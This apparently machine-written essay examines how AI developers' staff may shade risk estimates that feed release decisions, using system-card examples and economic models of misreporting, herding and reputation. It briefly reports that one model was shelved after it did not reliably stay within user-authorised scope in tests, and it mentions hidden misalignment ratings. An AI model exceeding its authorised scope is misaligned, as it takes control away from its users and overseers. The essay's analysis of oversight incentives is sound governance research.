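# Eliciting honest risk estimates from AI developers' staff when their answers affect release

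## How staff risk estimates enter release decisions

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before offering it to customers. These include giving practical help with biological weapons, breaking into computers, and speeding up AI research. Someone, usually an employee of the company, must then judge how dangerous the model is from the test results and from experience with it. This judgement is a risk estimate: a stated probability or rating that a model has a dangerous capability or will cause a defined harm. The company uses the estimate in its release decision, the choice to deploy, restrict, delay or shelve the model.

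Staff who estimate a product's risks often know which answer would delay its release, and many of them own part of the company. How far the company can rely on their estimates depends first on where those estimates enter the release process.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, publishes a long report, or system card, with each major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes most of the steps leading to one model's release decision. Because the model showed signs of unusual strength during training, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, a step it had taken with no earlier model. It opened an early version for internal use on February 24. Testers worked on several snapshots (copies saved at different points in training) and on a version without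 safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

The biology tests combined scores with expert judgements. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. In a trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered only an average below 1.8 notable. More than a dozen specialists also graded the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have considered the result worrying for novel weapons if at least a third of them had given a 4. The median grade was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

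Anthropic's subject specialists then write up their findings, the company asks for internal comments, and the documents go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how the new model changes the company's existing risk assessment. For Mythos Preview, the overall conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic nevertheless withheld the model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and instead gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

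### Thresholds, and tests that every model passes

Much of the written assessment depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance in a developer's safety policy, that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary policy, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers the automation of research. Its working definition is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) later explained on its policy page that this meant doubling the rate of overall progress in AI capabilities, rather than the productivity of its researchers.

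No single test measures either of these abilities directly, so developers have relied on rule-out tests. A rule-out test is a task easier than the threshold, which any model past the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails is below the threshold. A pass is much less informative, especially if many harmless models also pass.

Suppose, for example, that staff put a 10% chance on a new model being past the threshold, and that every model past it passes the test while only one in five of the others does. A fail lowers the estimate to zero, and a pass raises it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. Now suppose that models have improved so much that all of them pass, dangerous or not. Researchers call such a test saturated. A pass then leaves the estimate at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%, so it still rests on the staff's initial judgement.

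In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported that by April 2026 its automated tests of AI research ability no longer gave evidence that the new model fell short of the research threshold. Earlier cards had used these tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the top human performance thresholds on every task. One task is to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold, and Claude Opus 4.5, two generations earlier, had already reached 252-fold.

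Saturation was not total, since the virus protocol trial and the specialists still found plain weaknesses. But for the research threshold, Anthropic had to fall back on trends in capability scores over time, which it described as noisy and backward-looking, and on reports from its own staff about the model's strengths and weaknesses, including an internal survey. It called the staff reports inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but said it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. It had faced the same difficulty two months before, when it cleared Claude Opus 4.6 of an earlier version of the threshold and wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

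### Who estimates, who advises and who decides

At Anthropic, specialists estimate the risks, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer settles the risk assessment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's periodic Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's models add to that already posed by other developers' models. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors, although the co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it. Since April 2026, the trust has also received regular briefings and had a say in outside review.

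The card's description of the process does not cover who gives the internal comments, whether they comment separately or after hearing one another, or how much weight the officer gives the comments. Anthropic gives the job title of the person who settles the risk assessment, but it reports the decision to restrict Mythos Preview as its own, without naming a person or committee.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. Staff write up the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, and a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews it and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, overseen by a committee of the board. This process may change, since Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company was revising its rules after a security incident. Under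 Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Neither framework specifies how to get an estimate from an individual employee, such as whether to ask in private or whether to ask for a number.

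Internal assessments sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI, one of the most commercially successful companies in the field, had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. The case is weaker evidence about staff estimates, since the reported reason was the model's behaviour in tests and not anyone's stated probability. Still, an employee who gives a high risk estimate cannot assume that it will not harm the product.

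Anthropic's formal procedure seems to have changed little in the autumn of 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the latest dated entry on the policy page in November was the August Risk Report. The company did change the point at which it applies its standards. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had raised the safety and security requirements for starting to train its next generation of models and had delayed that training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a law requiring developers to assess risks before training or internal use. Under such a law, staff would have to estimate the danger of a model that does not exist yet.

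### Probabilities, ratings, forecasts and recommendations

Staff can answer "How dangerous is the model?" in several ways that are easy to confuse. One is to give the probability of a defined event, such as a 3% chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack within a year. Anyone can compare that probability with another number and, in principle, with what happens.

Most published assessments rate risk in words. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as "very low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The summary gives no number for either word, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk went from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, or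 from 1% to 5%. Words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August claims that a severe and pervasive kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Whether those four together justify "very unlikely" depends on what probabilities the words were meant to convey and on how far the four pieces of evidence overlap.

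The difference between forecasting an event and observing it had legal weight in November 2026. On November 9, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with stated uncertainty, that the model had not met the research threshold. A day later, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, and the prospectus relied on what the company expected from future models. Outsiders cannot check that expectation because Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models.

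The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that the existing model had crossed the threshold as well. He cited an estimate that progress was running at 1.88 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and noted that 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation came out at 2 or more. Those figures rule out a confident "no", but they don't establish a "yes", because most of the re-runs fell below 2 and the policy also requires that AI be responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. Stating the probability would have been more informative than either answer.

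A recommendation to release differs from a risk estimate because it also depends on values and alternatives. Two employees may both put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, but one recommends release because they think the benefits justify the risk, or that a competitor will release something worse next month, while the other recommends waiting. Similarly, Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons would stay low even with general release of Mythos Preview, but withheld the model for other reasons, which it said did not stem from its scaling policy. A manager who asks only "should we ship?" gets the estimate and the preference in one answer and cannot separate them afterwards.

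### Calibration

When staff give probabilities, the usual standard is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated person gives a 10% chance to each of many events, about one in ten of them happens. For example, if an employee gives each of ten models a 10% chance of proving dangerous and one later does, the estimates match the observed frequency.

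| Models | A's estimate for each | B's estimate for each | Proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 10% | 0% | 0 of 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 10% | 50% | 1 of 2 |

If two staff members, A and B, each estimate the risk of ten models, one of which is dangerous, both can be perfectly calibrated without being equally useful. A gives every model a 10% risk. B gives 50% to two models, including the dangerous one, and 0% to the other eight. A's estimates are useless for deciding which model to hold back. If the company delays every model with an estimate of 30% or more, it releases all ten on A's advice, but on B's advice it delays two and catches the dangerous one. A could have given the same estimates without reading any test reports, just by knowing the average rate of dangerous models. A company therefore needs estimates that are calibrated and that also differ between safe and dangerous models.

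Ten forecasts are too few to establish calibration. If the true chance is 10% each time and the cases are independent, there is a 35% probability that none of the ten events happens (0.9^10), and a forecaster who always said 1% would then look better than one who always said 10%. A rating of "low" can't be tested even this weakly, because no particular share of bad outcomes would prove it wrong.

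## Forming a belief and choosing what to report

An employee who says that a new AI model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident has first formed a belief from evidence, such as test results and their own experience with the model, and then decided what to tell the company. The two-stage reporting model treats these steps separately. The first stage produces a belief, written as a probability p, and the second produces a report, written as a probability r.

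A mistake in the belief is a sincere error. For example, an employee who has tried the model only on easy tasks might honestly conclude that the risk is 2%, when the company's full evidence supports 5%. Strategic distortion is a deliberate gap between belief and report, as when an employee believes 5% but says 2% because a higher figure might delay the release. (Some writers also use "two-stage" for procedures that collect estimates before and after a discussion. "Two-round" is a clearer name for those, since each person forms a belief and chooses a report in both rounds.)

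### How far a person shades an estimate

Suppose that the employee expects to lose an amount S for each unit of risk they state, where one unit is a probability of 1. The loss might come from shares that fall in value if the product is late, or from a manager's displeasure. Suppose also that misreporting has a personal cost, equal to k times the square of the gap between report and belief. The employee then chooses r to maximise

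−k(r − p)² − S·r

The slope of this expression with respect to r is −2k(r − p) − S. Setting the slope to zero gives

r = p − S/(2k)

If the result is negative, the employee reports zero, because nobody can state a probability below zero.

Suppose the employee believes the risk is 5%. If S is $60,000, each percentage point they report costs them $600. If k is $1,000,000, misreporting by one point costs them $100, and by three points $900. S/(2k) is then 0.03, so the employee reports 2%, three points below their belief.

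| Report | Loss from the stated risk | Cost of misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| 4% | $2,400 | $100 | $2,500 |
| 3% | $1,800 | $400 | $2,200 |
| 2% | $1,200 | $900 | $2,100 |
| 1% | $600 | $1,600 | $2,200 |
| 0% | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Because the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the distance from the truth, a small enough misreport adds less penalty than the person gains from it. So in this model everyone with a stake shifts their answer at least a little, however much they dislike lying. The size of the shift doesn't depend on the belief. If the shift is 3 percentage points, someone who believes the risk is 20% reports 17%, which would rarely change a decision, but everyone who believes it is 3% or less reports zero. For catastrophic risks, the difference between 0% and 3% may be the one that matters most. An employee who would gain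 from a delay has a negative S and overstates the risk by the same formula.

The closest published model is in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), which gives several reasons why misreporting might hurt the person who does it. A later check may expose the false report and lead to a penalty, falsifying evidence takes time and effort, and experiments suggest that many people simply dislike lying. One of his examples is a stockbroker's analyst whose firm also does business with the company being rated. That business gives the analyst a reason to recommend the company's shares, but a false recommendation can harm the analyst's pay and reputation, which depend on accuracy.

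Unlike the simple formula, Kartik's model lets the listener react. If a company's leaders know that staff shade their estimates down by three points, they can add three points back. But then they read an honest 5% as 8%, so an honest employee causes more alarm than their belief justifies and has a reason to start shading too. In Kartik's model, almost everyone misstates what they know and the listener corrects for it, but the speakers still bear the burden of lying. The correction also fails at the end of the scale, where people with different beliefs give the same extreme answer because they can't shade any further. In the example above, everyone from 0% to 3% says zero. Correcting is harder still for real leaders, who don't know each employee's S and k.

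The formula assumes that the employee loses the same amount for every extra point of stated risk. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives an example in which the loss comes all at once. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster. A small change in the forecast doesn't affect the forecaster's family unless it crosses the mayor's threshold.

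The same can happen with a release decision. Suppose a company delays any model with a stated risk of 4% or more, and that a delay costs the employee $900, with k as before. The employee will then lower their estimate by up to three points if that avoids the delay. They will report any belief below 4% or above 7% honestly, and report anything in between as just under 4%. A cluster of estimates just below a known threshold would therefore be a warning sign, although it could also arise if the model's risk really were close to the threshold. If staff don't know what threshold leaders will use, or how much weight one answer among dozens will get, each extra point of reported risk makes a delay only slightly more likely, so the smooth formula fits better.

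### Why one report cannot show which stage failed

A company that receives a report of 2% cannot tell how the employee arrived at it. The employee may believe the risk is 5% and have subtracted three percentage points, or may believe it is 2% because they saw too little evidence. They may also believe it is 3%, which is already too low, and have subtracted one more point. The company observes only the report r, which depends on both the belief p and the shift S/(2k).

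Asking more people reduces sincere errors that are independent, because the high and low ones partly cancel in the average. But if twenty employees all own shares and each reports a risk three points lower than they believe, the average is also lowered by three points. Sincere errors can survive averaging too, for instance if everyone relied on the same flawed test.

Comparing groups isn't decisive either. According to *Measurement*, a paper on how ageing affects people's answers about themselves, a gap between two groups' answers may reflect a real difference, a difference in how they respond to the question, or an unknown mixture of the two. If a company's security staff put a risk at 6% and its product staff put it at 2%, the security staff may have seen worse test results, the product staff may have more to lose from a delay, or both.

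To separate the two stages, a company has to change one while holding the other fixed. Better evidence changes what the employee believes. If a longer trial raises that belief from 5% to 8%, the report rises from 2% to 5%, which is still three points below the belief. Anonymity affects the report instead, because it protects the employee from anyone who might punish a high answer. Suppose a company shows all its staff the same evidence, then randomly assigns half to answer anonymously and half to answer under their names. If the anonymous half average 4% and the named half 2%, the difference probably comes from the reporting stage, because random assignment makes the two groups' beliefs about equal on average.

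An anonymous answer may still differ from the employee's true belief. In the worked case, suppose that $40,000 of the $60,000 stake is the expected reaction of managers and $20,000 is the effect of a delay on the employee's shares. Anonymity removes only the first part, so the shift falls from three points to one, and the employee reports 4% while believing 5%. Anonymity may also make the employee more willing to misreport, since nobody can later hold them to a wrong answer. If it cut k from $1,000,000 to $250,000, the shift would be 20,000/500,000, or four points. The employee would then report 1%, which is further from their belief than the 2% they would report under their own name. Whether anonymity helps depends on where the stake comes from and on why people dislike misreporting.

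### How survey researchers divide the process

Psychologists who study questionnaires have described in more detail how people arrive at an answer. In a paper in the National Academies' *Background Papers* for a project on survey methods, Roger Tourangeau divided answering into four steps: understanding the question, retrieving relevant facts from memory, making a judgement, and selecting a response. His example was a survey asking people whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. They may misunderstand which days count, merge two similar visits in memory, or misjudge how long ago a visit took place. Even if they get all of this right, they may leave something out to avoid embarrassment or invent something to avoid disappointing the interviewer. Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000) developed a book-length theory of survey answers in *The psychology of survey response*.

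The first three steps make up stage one of the two-stage model, and the fourth belongs to stage two. If an employee is asked whether a model could "significantly help" a novice build a weapon, they must decide what "significantly" means, recall what the model did in tests, and judge how much a novice would gain from it. An employee who makes a mistake in any of these steps can form a wrong belief without intending to mislead anyone.

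Errors at the fourth step can be accidental or deliberate. In a textbook account from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, people first convert their judgement into one of the available options, then edit the answer if they see a need to. An employee whose estimate is 3% and who has to choose between "low" and "moderate" may pick the wrong word without trying to influence the release. A gap between belief and report therefore counts as strategic distortion only if it comes from the editing.

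Tourangeau noted that people do not always follow the four steps in order. Some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished the question. When the answer affects a release, an employee may start from the answer they want and then look for evidence to support it. In a later review, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018), Tourangeau acknowledged that the approach had neglected motivational and social sources of error.

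### When the stake changes the belief

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to reach a conclusion because one wants it to be true, for example by looking hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accepting welcome evidence quickly. In the simple model, a person's stake affects only what they report. With motivated reasoning, it also affects what they believe, which makes the two stages harder to separate.

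Suppose an impartial reader of the evidence would conclude that the risk is 5%. An employee with shares in the company reads the same evidence, resolves several doubts in the company's favor, and comes to believe the risk is 3%. They then report 2%. Their report is three percentage points below the impartial estimate, as in the first example, but only one of those points is a deliberate distortion. If the company guaranteed perfect anonymity and removed every reason to misreport, this employee would sincerely say 3%.

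An aversion to lying could make this worse. An employee who finds it painful to report a 2% risk while believing it is 5% can avoid the pain by coming to believe 2%. Removing the stake before staff read the test results could therefore protect both the belief and the report, whereas removing it when they fill in the questionnaire can protect only the report. Paying them for accuracy at the questionnaire stage also protects only the report, unless they go back to the evidence.

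*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) treats wrong forecasts for large construction projects as the result of a similar mixture of planners' honest optimism and deliberate misstatement by people who want a project approved. It recommends incentives to discourage deception, and reference class forecasting to counter both problems. Planners using that method start from how similar past projects turned out, which leaves less room for wishful thinking or manipulation. AI developers can use the method only in part, because there is no long record of comparable models and the harm they caused.

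*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) is firmer about which cause matters more. It proposes that bias in big, strategically important projects that get plenty of attention from top management is likely to come mainly from political pressure, though honest errors of judgement are probably present too. It cites Martin Wachs, who looked back on more than 25 years of research on transport forecasts and found that a general incentive to misrepresent them drove the results.

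The release of a major AI model also matters strategically and has top management's attention, which is a reason to take deliberate distortion seriously. It is weaker evidence of how much distortion occurs among AI developers' staff. A transport planner usually produces a forecast to win approval for one project, while a specialist in biological weapons may have joined an AI company to prevent harm. Such a specialist might be more reluctant to misreport, which in the formula means a higher k.

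### When misreporting costs nothing

In the formula r = p − S/(2k), the shift grows without limit as k approaches zero. If employees lose nothing by lying, everyone with a positive stake reports zero, whatever they believe. But that result depends on employees always wanting the lowest possible figure. Most would presumably want strict precautions for a truly dangerous model, even if they would accept somewhat more risk than their leaders.

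Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of partial disagreement. Economists call the setting cheap talk, because the speaker faces no direct penalty for anything they say. In the standard example, the true state is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here t can stand for how dangerous a model is. The employee knows t, but the leaders do not. After hearing from the employee, the leaders choose a number y, which is how strict the precautions will be. The leaders lose (y − t)², so they want precautions that match the danger exactly. The employee loses (y − t + b)², so the employee wants precautions that are looser by a fixed amount b, the bias, which the leaders know.

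Full honesty is unstable for any positive b. If b is 0.1 and the leaders believe whatever they hear, an employee who knows that t is 0.6 will say 0.5 to get the precautions they prefer. If the leaders respond by adding 0.1 to every figure, the employee will say 0.4, and any other agreed way of reading exact figures fails for the same reason.

Vaguer statements can still convey information. Suppose the employee says only "low" or "high", and the leaders at first take "low" to mean below 0.5. They respond to "low" with precautions of 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75, the midpoints of the two ranges. An employee who knows that t is 0.55 wants precautions of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, and so says "low". The employee does the same for any t up to 0.6. Once the leaders realise this, they raise their responses to 0.3 and 0.8, and the employee starts saying "low" up to 0.65. The cutoff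 keeps rising by smaller and smaller steps until it settles at 0.7.

A short calculation gives the same result. If c is the cut, the leaders respond to "low" with c/2 and to "high" with (1 + c)/2. An employee exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two, so the precautions they want, c − b, must lie halfway between those responses:

c − b = c/2 + 1/4, and therefore c = 1/2 + 2b

With a bias b of 0.1, the cut is 0.7. The cut is 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3, for an adviser who prefers high values, which is the case derived in a 2025 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare.

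At a cut of 0.7, the leaders respond to "low" with 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, and the employee has no reason to deceive them. An employee whose estimate is 0.65 wants a response of 0.55, so they prefer 0.35 to 0.85. If their estimate is 0.75, they want 0.65 and prefer 0.85. The leaders still learn a good deal from the single word, which reduces their average squared error to 0.031 from the 0.083 they would get by choosing 0.5 every time.

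At a bias of 0.1, at most two messages can carry different information. For the employee to be indifferent at each boundary, every category must be 4b wider than the one above it, or 0.4 wider in this case. With three categories, even if the top one had almost no width, the middle one would need 0.4 and the bottom one 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale.

Crawford and Sobel proved a general version of this result. The speaker divides the range of possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. For any given conflict of interest, there is a maximum number of intervals. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem is correct.

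### What this implies for fine rating scales

Kartik also gives the formula for the maximum number of categories, which shows how quickly a disagreement makes ratings less precise. The last column of the table shows the width of the lowest category when the employee and the leaders use as many categories as they can.

| Bias b | Most categories that can carry information | Share of the scale in the lowest category |
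|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 70% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

A five-point scale, like the 0-to-4 scale on which specialists graded Claude Mythos Preview's help with biology, can carry five distinct messages only if the bias is below 0.025. A ten-point scale needs a bias below about 0.0056. If the bias is larger, staff can still use all ten points, but leaders learn no more than they would from a shorter scale. A leader who treats the difference between a 2 and a 3 as meaningful would then be assuming more precision than the answers have.

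A person who prefers low readings gives warnings that are more precise than their reassurances. At a bias of 0.1, "high" means the danger is in the top 30% of the scale, while "low" means only that it is somewhere in the bottom 70%. Leaders who know that their staff want to release the model should therefore learn more from a "high" than from a "low", and they should not assume that "low" means the bottom half of the scale just because the form has two boxes.

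The exact figures depend on assumptions that no company meets. Dangerous models are probably rare, so the states are not equally likely, and leaders do not know the size of each employee's bias. Communication can also fail completely. *Signaling Games* (2007) explains that a cheap-talk model always has an outcome in which the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them, even if the two want the same thing. If staff expect leaders to disregard the form, they have no reason to fill it in carefully, and leaders who expect this have no reason to read it. The same paper points out that talk is also useless if the speaker's preferences don't vary with the truth, as with an employee who would want to release the model however dangerous it was.

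Other evidence suggests that real reports can be more informative than the table implies. Kartik notes that people in experiments often reveal more than the theory of cheap talk predicts, which fits his view that lying usually has some downside for the speaker. In his worked example, with a bias of 0.3, talk conveys nothing if lying has no downside. But some information gets through if the speaker gives honesty more than a twentieth of the weight they give the decision, and reports approach what the speaker knows as the weight on honesty rises. A developer that wants usable answers on a fine scale can therefore either bring its staff's interests closer to its own or increase the downside of a false answer.

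## What a high estimate costs the person who gives it

A risk estimate gets more distorted the more the person giving it stands to gain or lose from the release decision. For many employees of AI developers, the easiest part of that stake to measure is their shares in the company.

### Shares in the company

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Its roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, but holdings vary widely. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) cites investors' estimates that at least 400 early employees held $100 million or more. The company's filing does not show who holds how much, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.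 One research firm estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity, but Reuters could not verify the figure.

Suppose an employee holds $44 million in shares, and a delayed release would lower the share price by 1%, costing them $440,000. If each percentage point they add to their risk estimate makes a delay 0.1 percentage points more likely, each point costs them $440 on average. With the same personal cost of misreporting as in the earlier worked example, they would understate the risk by 2.2 points. Someone with ten times as much influence over the decision would understate it by 22 points. Shares of equal value would therefore bias the estimate of the person who settles a risk assessment much more than that of one of a hundred people answering a survey.

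Staff cannot sell their shares quickly to escape this conflict. Anthropic let them sell 10% on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after its first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of a sale in advance and then wait at least 30 days, a period the company is extending to 60 days for many of them, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules limit insider trading, but they also mean an employee who sees an alarming test result will usually still hold shares when a release delay becomes public.

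Employees who plan to give their wealth away also have a stake in the share price. Anthropic employees who joined before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company matches each pledged share three to one. A fall in the share price would reduce the value of the gift and presumably of the match. An employee with no interest in personal wealth might still lower a risk estimate to protect the donation.

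### Paying risk evaluators in cash

A company could remove much of this stake by paying its risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. The cost would be modest if they were a small part of the staff. For example, replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, and Anthropic raised more than 2,000 times that amount in its share sale.

Shares that evaluators already own are a harder problem. Switching evaluators to a cash salary doesn't remove shares they have held since 2022, so the company would have to buy those shares from its experienced evaluators or rely on recent recruits. It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, since engineers comment on drafts and ordinary staff answer surveys. Evaluators paid only in cash would still depend on the company staying in business.

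The main objection to the proposal is that shares make a warning more believable. An employee who says "this model is too dangerous to release" and would lose a lot of money if the company agreed is sending what economists call a costly signal. Colleagues may also be more likely to trust evaluators who share the same rewards, and less likely to see them as opponents of the company's work.

The table uses invented figures to illustrate the tradeoff in this argument. In this example, one in ten models is dangerous, evaluators paid in cash warn freely, and evaluators who hold shares warn only when they feel sure.

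| | Paid in cash | Paid partly in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a warning if the model is safe | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 33% | 77% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 1.4% | 4.3% |

A warning from evaluators who hold shares is much more credible than one from evaluators paid in cash, but those with shares fail to warn about four in ten dangerous models, compared with one in ten for those paid in cash. The better arrangement depends partly on whether a company's problem is that evaluators keep quiet or that leaders ignore them.

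Critics of the objection reply that in a sound process, leaders should not need to see someone sacrifice money before they act on a warning. Evaluators should estimate the risk as objectively as they can, and the company should then do what it committed to do at that level of risk, regardless of how loyal the evaluators seem or how much money the warning cost them.

Real processes fall short of this ideal, and even rules written in advance leave room for argument, as the dispute over whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the research threshold showed. But the case for paying evaluators in cash doesn't depend on a perfect process. Leaders can follow up a doubtful warning with more tests, but they may have no reason to look further if nobody warns them. It is also hard to judge how much weight a shareholder's warning deserves, because leaders may not know how many shares each evaluator owns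 or how much that person cares about money. Cash therefore seems the better way to pay the people who produce the estimates.

### Agreeing with whoever spoke first

An employee who owns no shares in the company still has a career to protect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who care about their professional reputation may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own. Economists call this reputational herding, and Scharfstein and Stein also applied it to decisions inside firms.

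Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, say in turn whether a new model is dangerous. Beforehand, everyone puts the chance of danger at 40%. Each evaluator then gets a private clue from working with the model. Half of all evaluators are skilled, and their clues are right 80% of the time. The other half get clues that are right 50% of the time. Nobody knows who is skilled, so any one clue has a 65% chance of being right. When the leaders later find out whether the model was dangerous, they put the chance that an evaluator is skilled at 62% after a correct answer and 29% after a wrong one.

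Ana's clue points to safety, so she says "safe", which lowers the estimated chance of danger to 26%. Ben's clue points to danger, which cancels hers and brings his own estimate back to 40%. "Safe" still has a 60% chance of being right, so it is the better answer for his career. If the leaders took his answer at face value, he could expect them to put the chance that he is skilled at 48% after he says "safe" and 42% after he says "dangerous". Ben therefore says "safe" whatever his clue, and leaders who understand this learn nothing from him. They still put the risk at 26%, although the two clues together support 40%. A third evaluator would face the same choice as Ben and also say "safe".

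If Ana had said "dangerous", the chance of danger would have been 55%, and Ben's clue would still have determined which answer was more likely to be right, so he would have answered honestly. When people start out expecting a model to be safe, herding therefore tends to suppress warnings more than reassurances.

Asking Ben before he hears Ana's answer would solve the problem in this example, because his clue alone would raise the chance of danger from 40% to 55%. But if dangerous models were rarer and the initial chance were 10%, the same clue would raise it only to 17%, and answering "safe" would still be better for his career, even in private. His answer to a yes-or-no question would then not reveal a clue that had raised the risk by more than half.

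Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required skilled people to make similar errors, so that disagreement would itself suggest a lack of skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that herding also occurs when the clues are independent, as they are for Ana and Ben. In a symmetrical case like theirs, the only exception is when both outcomes start out exactly equally likely. Similar errors still make herding stronger, which matters for AI developers because several evaluators may rely on the same flawed test.

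Concern for reputation can also make people sound too certain. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, argue that even good experts avoid admitting what they don't know. They find that when a question may have no answer, checking whether it was answerable encourages honesty more than checking whether the expert's prediction came true. A manager could therefore credit an evaluator who said that a test could not settle the question, if later work shows the evaluator was right.

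### Avoiding the appearance of bias

Ana and Ben want to look skilled. An evaluator may also want to look impartial, and this can distort their advice even if they share the leaders' aims. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) analysed an adviser who twice advises a decision maker unsure of the adviser's motives. The adviser is either good, and wants exactly what the decision maker wants, or biased, and wants one particular decision whatever the evidence.

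In a release decision, the biased adviser might be an employee who wants every model held back. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, that the adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time, and that leaders see a 50% chance that the adviser is biased. In the last round there is no future reputation to protect, so a good adviser tells the truth and a biased one always warns. Only the good adviser ever says "safe", so leaders can trust that answer and put the chance of danger at 20% after hearing it. After hearing "dangerous", they put it at only 60%, although a good adviser's evidence would justify 80%. If they were 90% sure that the adviser was good, they would put it at 75%. A trusted adviser therefore has more influence, so even someone who cares only about good decisions has a reason to protect that trust.

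This gives the good adviser a reason to lie in the first round. If leaders expect good advisers to be honest and biased ones always to warn, their trust in an adviser changes as follows.

| First-round advice | What the model proves to be | Chance that the adviser is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | Dangerous | 44% |
| "Dangerous" | Safe | 17% |
| "Safe" | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning damages the adviser's reputation, because a biased adviser would have given it too. An unbiased evaluator who expects a more dangerous model next year may call this year's model safe to be believed later. Morris proved that if the unbiased adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice in the first round carries no information.

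Concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers, and the first round of advice helps the decision maker learn whom to trust. In Morris's model, either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the circumstances.

The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the listeners suspect. Honest evaluators have a reason to understate risk to executives who worry that some staff oppose any release, and to overstate it to a public that suspects company staff of playing down danger. The same person might then give a low figure in a meeting and a high one in an interview, while believing something in between.

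### Keeping quiet

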